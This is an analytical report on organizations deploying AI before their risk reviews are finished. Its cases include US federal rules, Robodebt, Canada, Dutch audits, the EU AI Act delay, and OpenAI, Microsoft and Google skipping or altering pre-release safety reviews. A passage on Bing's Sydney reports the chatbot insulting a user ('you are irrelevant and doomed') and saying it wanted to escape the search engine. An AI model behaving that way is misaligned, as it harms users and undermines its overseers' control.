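# When organizations order AI into use before their own risk review is finished

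## Adoption orders, internal reviews and the order in which they happen

A deployment mandate is an order from an executive or agency head to put an AI system into use, or to have staff use it, either immediately or by a set date. Large employers have issued such orders, and the Pentagon did so in December 2025. An internal review is the organization's own assessment of a system's risks. It may consist of testing, a security authorization, a safety board's decision or an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of whom a system may affect, how it may fail and what limits the harm. A sequencing rule is a written rule on whether the review or the use must come first, and on what happens if the review is late.

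Mandates and reviews usually come from different people in the same organization. An executive who sets a launch date is held responsible for missing it, while a reviewer is held responsible for a data leak or a wrong decision about somebody's benefits and gains little from the launch. This is consistent with survey data in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favor speed over AI security controls. A sequencing rule is meant to settle the order of review and adoption before anyone has a launch to defend.

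### Who reviews, and what each reviewer can block

In the US government, the security authorizing official has the strongest power to block a system. This senior official decides whether an agency can accept the risk of running it, and the formal acceptance is called an authorization to operate. Circular A-130 (2016), the White House policy on federal information systems, requires this authorization before any system becomes operational. Under the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a refusal keeps a new system out of operation and halts all activity on one already running. In a later question-and-answer guide, NIST (2021) added that the official cannot delegate the decision and that a system's owner cannot also be its authorizing official. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare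 and Medicaid, the chief information officer holds the role. The official also weighs mission needs, so an executive's wish to move quickly can be a legitimate factor in the decision.

Under the same circular, an agency's senior privacy official approves each system's privacy plan before authorization. If the system handles personal data, that official also reviews the whole file before the authorizing official decides. The privacy official can stall a launch by withholding approval of the plan, but the authorizing official makes the final decision to accept the risk.

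Chief AI officers are newer, and their position is odder because they promote AI adoption but can also waive AI safeguards. Their job description comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. They oversee the safeguards for high-impact AI, the federal label for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and they can waive those safeguards for a particular system. The White House, in its *Fact Sheet* (2025), described them as "change agents and AI advocates".

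The memo also requires an independent reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in developing the system. The reviewer writes comments for the official who signs to accept the risk, but has no veto. OMB encourages agencies to have this signing official be someone accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. This is nearly the opposite of the security rule, which keeps the system's owner and authorizer separate. Passing either the AI risk process or the security process does not exempt a system from the other.

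Boards vary more in their authority. Large agencies must have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, but the memo does not expressly let the board refuse a given tool. At an AI company, a safety board may decide whether a model is released or may only advise, depending on company policy. In other organizations, the work mostly falls to legal and compliance teams, according to research by SHRM, the human resources association, cited in Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026).

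### Before, by a date, during or after

The strictest sequencing rule is a gate: use cannot begin until a named person or body approves. The authorization to operate is a gate.

A comply-or-stop deadline is looser because it lets existing uses continue until a set date, after which they must meet the safeguards or be shut off. US agencies faced such a deadline for high-impact AI in April 2026.

Review can also continue while a system is in use. After a federal system receives its first authorization, it may move to "ongoing" authorization, in which the authorizing official uses fresh monitoring information to keep deciding whether the system may run. NIST allows this only after a complete initial review. An organization that launches first and tests as it goes has skipped that initial review.

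Some organizations review AI use only after an incident. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors had trouble telling at what stage of a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. A late review may therefore result from confusion rather than a decision to skip it.

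### How a rule gives way

An extension gives an agency more time to meet a requirement, while a waiver exempts the agency from it. Under OMB's memo, the chief AI officer can grant a waiver only after finding in writing that compliance would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. The second ground for a waiver is still broad, and an agency whose head has just declared a tool critical is well placed to invoke it.

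A pilot exemption lets a trial run without the full safeguards. OMB asks that the pilot be "of limited scale and duration", that the chief AI officer certify it, and that people can opt in and out when possible, but it sets no numeric limit on scale or duration. Security practice is tighter. NIST permits no interim authorization, but an authorizing official can approve a short period of live testing with an end date and restrict it to a few users, certain hours or the functions that need the test.

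Reclassification changes a system's risk label or deployment status so that a requirement no longer applies to it. The federal "high-impact" label depends largely on the words "principal basis". A tool that ranks benefit claims for a human caseworker is high-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision, but not if it is one input among many. An official can find in writing that a tool is not high-impact, and the agency must publish a summary of that finding. The finding is sometimes correct, but outsiders will struggle to tell because the answer depends on how much caseworkers rely on the ranking when they have many claims waiting.

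Shortened testing is harder to spot because there is still a review on record. Ontario's rules require that AI systems be tested on representative data. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the vendor's test sample for a facial recognition service that checks residents' identity was too small and did not reflect the province's population, and that the ministry had not addressed the gaps. The effect on people missing from the sample is the same whether the cause was haste or inattention.

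Then there is plain disregard. The date comes, people use the system, and nobody signs anything.

### Thirty tools in ninety days

In an invented example, an agency head orders 30 AI tools into use within 90 days, or about 64 working days. Three reviewers work separately, and each needs 15 working days per tool. By the deadline, each has finished four tools and barely started a fifth, leaving 18 of the 30 reviews unfinished. At that pace, the last review ends on working day 150, about 17 weeks late. Finishing on time would have taken eight reviewers.

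| Rule, or way of giving way | What happens to the 18 tools |
|---|---|
| Gate | They stay off, and come into use as approvals arrive over the next 17 weeks. |
| Comply-or-stop deadline on day 90 | Any already in use go off until they meet the safeguards. |
| Review alongside use | All run while the reviewers work through the queue. |
| Review after an incident | All run. A tool gets a review only if it fails and somebody notices. |
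| Extension to day 180 | All run unreviewed in the meantime. On day 180, six reviews are still unfinished. |
| Waiver | All run without the requirement for as long as the waiver lasts. |
| Pilot exemption | All run, for a limited group and a limited time. |
| Reclassification | If officials relabel ten as low-risk, those ten run and eight stay in the queue. |
| Shortened testing | None is left over: at six days per review from the start, all 30 get approval on time. |
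| Disregard | All run, and no document records why. |

The gate and the comply-or-stop deadline both leave unreviewed tools off, but they put the burden on different people. The tools stay off under a gate without anyone acting, and the agency head has to explain a missed target. Under a comply-or-stop deadline, somebody has the much less pleasant task of switching off tools that staff may have used for three months.

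Reviewers under pressure to show progress will be tempted to take the easy tools first. If they do, the 18 left over include most of the dangerous ones, and "12 of 30 reviewed" overstates how much of the risk anyone has examined. An agency may also shorten the queue legitimately, for example by relying on another organization's security file for a shared system, provided its own official reads the file and accepts the risk.

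Real queues have grown faster than this one. The US Internal Revenue Service reported 10 AI uses in August 2022 and had 126 in June 2025, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### The case for speed

Waiting to adopt AI also harms people, though less visibly than a bad system does. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom relied on generative AI to keep pace with sighted colleagues. Where employers banned it, several used it secretly, three of them on personal laptops. One described the alternative as accepting "lower productivity and being slower". OMB's template for impact assessments requires agencies to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it. Thin staffing,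 a risk-averse culture and slow procurement also delay federal adoption, according to Brookings researchers, so a firm date from leadership may be the only thing that gets a hesitant agency to act.

Staff who cannot get an approved tool may also find their own. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey, carried out with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, a figure that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites. Thomson Reuters put unsanctioned use at about 27% among government professionals in 2026. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* links the habit to slow purchasing and long security reviews, and notes that a $20 monthly subscription can be too small for a procurement office to notice. On this view,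 the alternative to adopting a half-reviewed tool is that staff use one the organization does not know about.

The surveys show that unapproved use is common. They are weaker evidence that slow reviews cause it, because employees who ignore a good approved tool also count toward the 44%. Some of the most striking figures come from interested parties. *Shadow AI Crisis*, from the data security vendor Kiteworks, reports that 64% of public servants use personal logins at work where their agencies provide no approved tools.

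The remaining argument for speed is that some faults appear only in use, so even a long, careful review before launch cannot find them. Test data become outdated, users do things no tester thought of, and a model behaves differently in a real workflow. OMB requires monitoring after deployment partly to catch "unforeseen circumstances".

### The case for review first

Some harm cannot be reversed. An agency can restore a benefit it wrongly cut, but not the tenancy the claimant lost in the meantime, and no one can recall source code once it is on an outsider's server. The people who bear these losses often did not choose the launch date. OMB presumes AI to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in areas that include patient diagnosis, asylum, benefit eligibility and the identification of criminal suspects. Launching a system in these areas before fixing its faults exposes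 people to those faults.

A system in daily use is also hard to withdraw. Staff forget the old procedure or leave, and managers build budgets around the savings. The burden of proof also shifts at launch, from advocates who had to show that the system was safe enough to a reviewer who has to show that it is bad enough to justify the disruption of removing it. The reviewer has to meet this higher standard over the objections of colleagues who now depend on the system.

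Faults that appear only in use are a good reason to run a small, monitored trial with an end date, but a poor reason to give everyone 18 unreviewed tools. The worry that staff will use unapproved tools supports quickly approving a decent general-purpose chatbot. It has almost no bearing on a system that scores asylum claims, because caseworkers won't buy one themselves. The case for speed is strong when users can see and undo a tool's errors, and weaker when the errors affect people outside the organization.

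### When a rule has held

A rule requiring risk review before use held if the review was unfinished at the deadline and the organization delayed, narrowed or stopped the use. If the review finished in time, the rule was not tested. If an extension or waiver left an unreviewed system running as before, the rule did not hold, even if the permission was lawful. A pilot counts as narrowing only if it reached fewer people, or did less, than the mandate called for. A review that omitted something the rule required in order to meet the deadline counts as unfinished. The test concerns only the order of review and use, so a rule can hold even when it keeps a harmless, useful tool from people who need it.

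Four questions help to predict whether a rule will hold.

1. Who can waive it? A waiver from someone who also answers for adoption is easier to get than one from someone who does not.
2. What happens by default when the date passes? Under some rules the system stays off unless someone acts, and under others it stays on unless someone acts.
3. Who outside the organization can enforce it? OMB's memo creates no rights for the public, so a person whom an unreviewed federal system has harmed needs some other law to sue under. An auditor can embarrass an agency but usually cannot switch anything off.
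4. Does anything technically block access? The US cybersecurity agency CISA blocked ChatGPT on its systems, and its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, used it for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026). The block did not stop the person at the top, but it did mean that there had to be an exception, which the agency later had to explain.

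Case counts are likely to make sequencing rules look less effective than they are, because failures can lead to lawsuits, audits and news stories, while a review that successfully delays a project may leave only an internal email. Federal disclosure rules add to this bias, since agencies must publish their waivers but OMB's memo has no such requirement for refusals. Many other AI uses are not publicly reported at all. GAO found that 65 of the 126 AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research.

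## Automated government decisions and the first duties to assess before use, 2015 to 2026

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing it money, using an automated system that the public called Robodebt. Months before the first letters went out, officials had a written warning that the system's debt calculation did not follow the law.

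Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. Its software matched two sets of records and did a division. Canada and the European Union have since written rules requiring government systems to be assessed before use, and Canada's rules cover simple automation as well as AI.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. The tax office held the totals that employers declared, often for a whole year. DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years. When the figures differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

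Robodebt removed most of the officer's work. It divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the recipient had reported. Unless the recipient went online and explained the difference, DHS could treat it as undeclared income and demand repayment, with a possible 10% penalty.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits and gets a bill.

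A DHS planning paper from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme.

### How the legal warning disappeared

The government elected in 2013 had made budget control a priority, and DHS had 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three financial years. In November 2014 Mark Withnell, the DHS manager responsible for payment integrity, estimated that clearing them would save close to A$1 billion over four years. Savings on that scale depended on keeping staff out of the process and on getting a place in the May 2015 Budget, so a Cabinet committee had to approve a proposal by March.

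A separate department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for welfare policy and law. Its review went as follows.

1. On 7 November 2014 a DSS policy official advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend such debts in court. Five days later a colleague wrote that DSS would take the idea "off the table".
2. On 18 December a DSS lawyer added, in a single sentence, that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Nobody told DHS before Christmas.
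3. DHS had meanwhile drafted its budget proposal. On the attached checklist, somebody answered "yes" to whether DHS had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the plan needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that DHS had consulted its own lawyers about the draft or the checklist.
4. DSS raised the need for new legislation with DHS in January and February 2015, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The DHS brief to ministers, dated 12 February, included the point. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.
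5. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet contained no mention of averaging or legal risk. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change.
6. On 25 March the Cabinet committee approved it, as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

The minister's signature had put legal change on the agenda, but 11 days later it was no longer there. Those who drafted the proposal had described it so that the requirement to change the law seemed not to apply, which is close to reclassification. Nobody waived the requirement, and no official could have, since only parliament can change the law. Cabinet never saw the DSS lawyers' advice, so it never had to decide whether to overrule them.

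A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. In its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commission rejected the idea that the plan had really changed by March. The number of reviews was the same and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion, so the commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed averaging was gone. It also suggested that legislating was unattractive because parliament would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years before.

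In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the two departments prepared the Cabinet submission. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. In the commission's account, one DSS officer recalled finding the idea laughable and another said it made him want to swear, but neither told DHS. The one-sentence legal advice arrived seven weeks after it was first requested. DSS was right on the law but slow and polite, and the budget timetable favored DHS, which kept drafting the submission.

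DHS had some grounds for its approach. It had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. A DHS officer also testified that, after many conversations with the department's legal division, the consensus was that reviews and appeals already dealt with the risk of inaccurate debts. But relying on appeals meant that recipients would have to check the debts themselves, after launch, for income up to five years old, even though DHS's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

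### From pilot to refunds

DHS skipped a second review in September 2016, when it launched the full online system without properly evaluating its 2015 pilots. Only about 40% of people in the pilots had made contact, which strongly suggested that the system would average the income of most recipients. DHS went from about 1,000 recipients in the last trial stage to 20,000 letters a week, and had scheduled user testing of the screens for 2017, after the launch. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

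DHS paused the system that month after extensive press coverage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the system and reported in April that it complied with the law. The system then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. This was the commission's other finding of corrupt conduct. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and DSS never had the advice finalized.

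Litigation finally ended the practice. Facing a Federal Court case, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on it that November, five years after the first DSS warning.

It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that this settlement did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 claimants had registered, that the new settlement totalled A$548.5 million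 and that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

To close the gap of March 2015, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question when it goes to Cabinet ministers, and state whether the government's central legal office has reviewed and agreed with the advice. The anti-corruption investigators report that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process. Officials can still describe a proposal misleadingly, but they would now have to attach any contrary legal advice.

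### Canada's assessment before launch

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, while Robodebt was still running. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before putting a system into live use. It covers systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights or interests, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

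The assessment is a scored questionnaire. As the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, it asks about effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, how long those effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. The percentage score puts the system at one of four levels, and the level determines the safeguards. In the directive's 2024 version, the main ones were these:

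| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | Not required | The system | Nobody |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Required | The system | Nobody |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Required | A person | The department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Required | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

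Only systems at levels III and IV need approval before use. At the lower levels, the department must finish its paperwork first, but nobody has to approve it. The boundary between levels II and III is therefore important, and the department scores itself. If it reports enough safeguards, it can also deduct 15% from its impact score, which may move a system from level III to level II and remove the requirements for a human decision-maker and for approval.

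An official willing to tick "no legislation required" could presumably fill in this questionnaire the same way. Publishing the review is a better protection. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says that, from level II upward, the department must publish the outside experts' review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. In Australia, DHS consulted no welfare groups while designing Robodebt. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the sector's main national body was writing to the minister about the faults of averaging. A published assessment would have let it object earlier.

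The requirement to publish assessments before launch was added later. The original directive required departments to complete the assessment before production and to publish the results, but did not clearly require them to publish before production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended closing that gap. Until it was closed, an outsider who saw a live system with no published assessment could not tell whether the assessment was late, had never been done, or was finished but unpublished.

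The evidence on compliance is thin. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, traced how the tool has evolved and named users including the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. This shows that departments do carry out assessments, including in sensitive areas. Finding out how many skipped or delayed them would require comparing the published assessments with a full list of automated systems.

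### The Dutch count of unassessed systems

Dutch auditors have tried to make such a list. In the Netherlands' own benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of childcare benefit fraud. Algorithms had a central role in selecting them, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), and the government later set up a public register of algorithms.

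The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organizations about every AI system they were using or had tried in the past five years. All 70 replied, reporting 433 systems: 120 in use, 167 in trials, 141 discontinued and five of unknown status. Only 22 of the systems were in the public register, although not all 433 had to be.

The full Dutch text of the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) breaks down the 287 AI systems in use or on trial by whether their risks had been assessed. Organizations reported a risk assessment for 132 systems (46%) and none for 81 (28%), and did not know whether one existed for the other 74 (26%). The widely reported finding that more than half lacked an assessment combines the last two groups, so the actual share without one is between 28% and 54%.

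The 46% is a high estimate of review before use, because the question also covered assessments made during use, and some of the 132 systems may have gone live before they were assessed. The auditors did not check the quality of any assessment, and some were only quick scans. They also excluded military and national security systems, along with civil servants' use of chatbots on personal accounts.

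Some of the gap is defensible. Several organizations planned to assess a system only when they put it into use, and one said it was running its pilot to find out how the AI would work and with what data. A search tool that reads only public documents also needs little review. The gap is harder to defend for the 30 systems that organizations themselves considered high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a third of which had no assessment.

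The risk labels were not very reliable. Three organizations classified their fingerprint-comparison systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. Different uses may explain some of the variation, but the auditors also pointed to an incentive to choose a lower label, since high-risk systems would have to meet the Act's strict requirements. One organization reported that its developers spent so much time on accountability tasks that it could be paralyzing, and others could not tell when an assessment was good enough.

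The audit made no recommendations, as is usual for this short format. Three months later, the same auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit, reported in *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) that it had found no risk assessment for 84 of the 126 most important public cloud services in central government (67%). Skipping the assessment looks like a general habit in buying technology, including AI.

### The EU's duty to assess, and its postponement

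The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, makes an assessment before first use compulsory for some organizations. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including decisions about benefits, jobs, policing and migration. Before first using such a system, the organization must set out:

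- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system may affect, and what harm it could do them
- who will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs

The organization must then notify a national regulator of the results, but Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve them. A ministry could finish a worrying assessment, submit the results and launch the system the next day, unless another law prevented it.

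The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, four months after US agencies' own deadline for high-impact AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for listed uses would then have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported.

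The European Union settled on fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delays the AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay also covers the duty in Article 27 to assess effects on fundamental rights. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

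The official case for delay is that the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready in time. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs and jeopardized the rules' effective application. This worry is reasonable, given that Dutch agencies were already struggling to tell what counted as a sufficient assessment.

Critics objected to the extra time without full safeguards. Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* mentioned civil society groups' concerns and described the delay as 16 more months of "lighter-touch regulation". The argument about standards is also weaker for Article 27 than for the rest of the package. Manufacturers need technical standards to show that a product is accurate and secure, but a benefits agency does not need them to work out who its claimants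 are and how a wrong decision would affect them. The agency would still lack some information, because Article 27 expects it to draw on documentation from the system's supplier, and the supplier's duty to provide it moved to the same later date.

The delay also means that more systems will fall under the old rules. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Under the new regulation, if one unit was lawfully sold or put into service before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. Government systems are exempt only temporarily. On the original timetable, those already in use had until August 2030 to comply. A ministry that wants to avoid assessing a new benefits system before launch therefore has a reason to put it into service by 1 December 2027.

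## Launch dates and safety testing at AI companies, 2022 to 2025

Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act impose duties on organizations that use AI, but the American companies that built the leading chatbots between 2022 and 2025 mostly wrote their own rules on what testing was required before a release. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI business, pointed out in April 2025 that companies could break such voluntary commitments without real consequence.

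Outsiders first learned whether the companies were following these rules when employees spoke to reporters, often anonymously. In 2026 several insiders testified under oath in a federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk claimed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president had abandoned its charitable mission. The testimony is the best evidence available, though Musk's lawyers were using it to make a case against the company.

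### Microsoft's India test and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds its models into Microsoft products. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models for both companies. A model that crossed a capability threshold the companies had agreed on went to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment includes building the model into a product such as the Bing search engine. Staff prepared a file for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

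On paper, this process was a required check before release. Microsoft dated the process to 2021, but AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates this description of it to 26 October 2023. The wording in force during the India test may have been different.

In 2022 Microsoft gave some Bing users in India a version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its readiness for very advanced AI, testified about the episode. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself presented a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

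Campbell argues that skipping reviews can become a habit. If staff may skip a review whenever a model seems harmless, someone has to judge it harmless without the review meant to establish that. When the guess turns out to be right, the next skip becomes easier to defend. The argument's weakness is that it depends on a forecast of how people will behave later, with more dangerous models, and the India test alone can't verify that forecast.

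Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. According to his secondhand account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said GPT-4 was first released in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it.

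Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of a New Yorker investigation. So Shaw's main denial was wrong. His mention of a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021.

Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored". But TechCrunch lists the India test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and the directors who had opposed him stepped down.

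In this case, the rule that review comes before deployment was not followed. Nobody has produced a waiver, and Microsoft's description of the Deployment Safety Board mentions no exemption for small trials. The board had the authority to review the model but relied on somebody to submit it, and Microsoft, which ran Bing, could start a test on its own. Once the board knew about the test, it could still have objected to the wider release, but if Kokotajlo's account is right, it did not.

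### What the Indian users reported

Launching to a small group first is supposed to reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. This apparently happened in India, but nobody at Microsoft who could act on the complaints seems to have noticed them.

On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Another user thought the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", Semafor reported. The customer service representative asked whether this was a Bing issue.

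Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited set of users in February 2023. Within days, its chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but a complaint about such behavior had already been on Microsoft's website for almost three months. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

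These complaints are weaker evidence about GPT-4 than they seem. Microsoft said that Sydney had been running in India since late 2020 on earlier models, so the rude replies may have come from one of those. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resembled those American users saw later.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's partner, OpenAI, had also warned it of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if it built the early model into Bing. The decision to launch was Microsoft's. In its statement for the UK summit, Microsoft defended its preparation, saying it had done several rounds of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and had released the system gradually so that it could fix problems before more people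 had access. After the February stories, it limited the length of conversations because long sessions tended to confuse the model.

### The model that supposedly needed no review

The best-documented attempt to bypass the Deployment Safety Board came from inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer until 2024, testified in a video deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Futurism's *Under Oath* gives the same account.

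Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went to the board.

If no one had checked Altman's statement, the model would have skipped the review without a waiver, because the rule would have seemed not to apply. Officials in Australia had used much the same method in March 2015, when the Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet with a note that it needed no legislation. The review at OpenAI took place because one senior executive asked the lawyer. Her testimony does not show that the review delayed or changed the release, so this cannot count as a case in which the rule held.

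Musk's lawyer went further, alleging that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. If he meant the model that Murati described, her testimony contradicts the claim that it was released without a review. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. He was assuming that the lawyer could prove the allegations.

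It is unclear how useful this board's reviews were. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *Making AI models is “more like alchemy than chemistry,” Toner says*. Kokotajlo's impression was that OpenAI's safety procedures, including this board, rarely slowed anything down. When a board approves every model, the models may be safe or the reviews may be lax, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the board's files.

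### Google's Bard and the edited risk evaluation

In February 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Microsoft of pressing on despite the Indian complaints and "forcing Google to abandon their own caution". Google had moved quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

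Google published principles for AI in 2018, and its Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, reviewed products against them. In March 2023, two of the group's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release, according to the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Nico Grant and Karen Weise, 2023). They believed that the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready. Gennai then changed the document. Two unnamed people familiar with the process told the newspaper that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

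Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers' job did not include advising on whether to go ahead.

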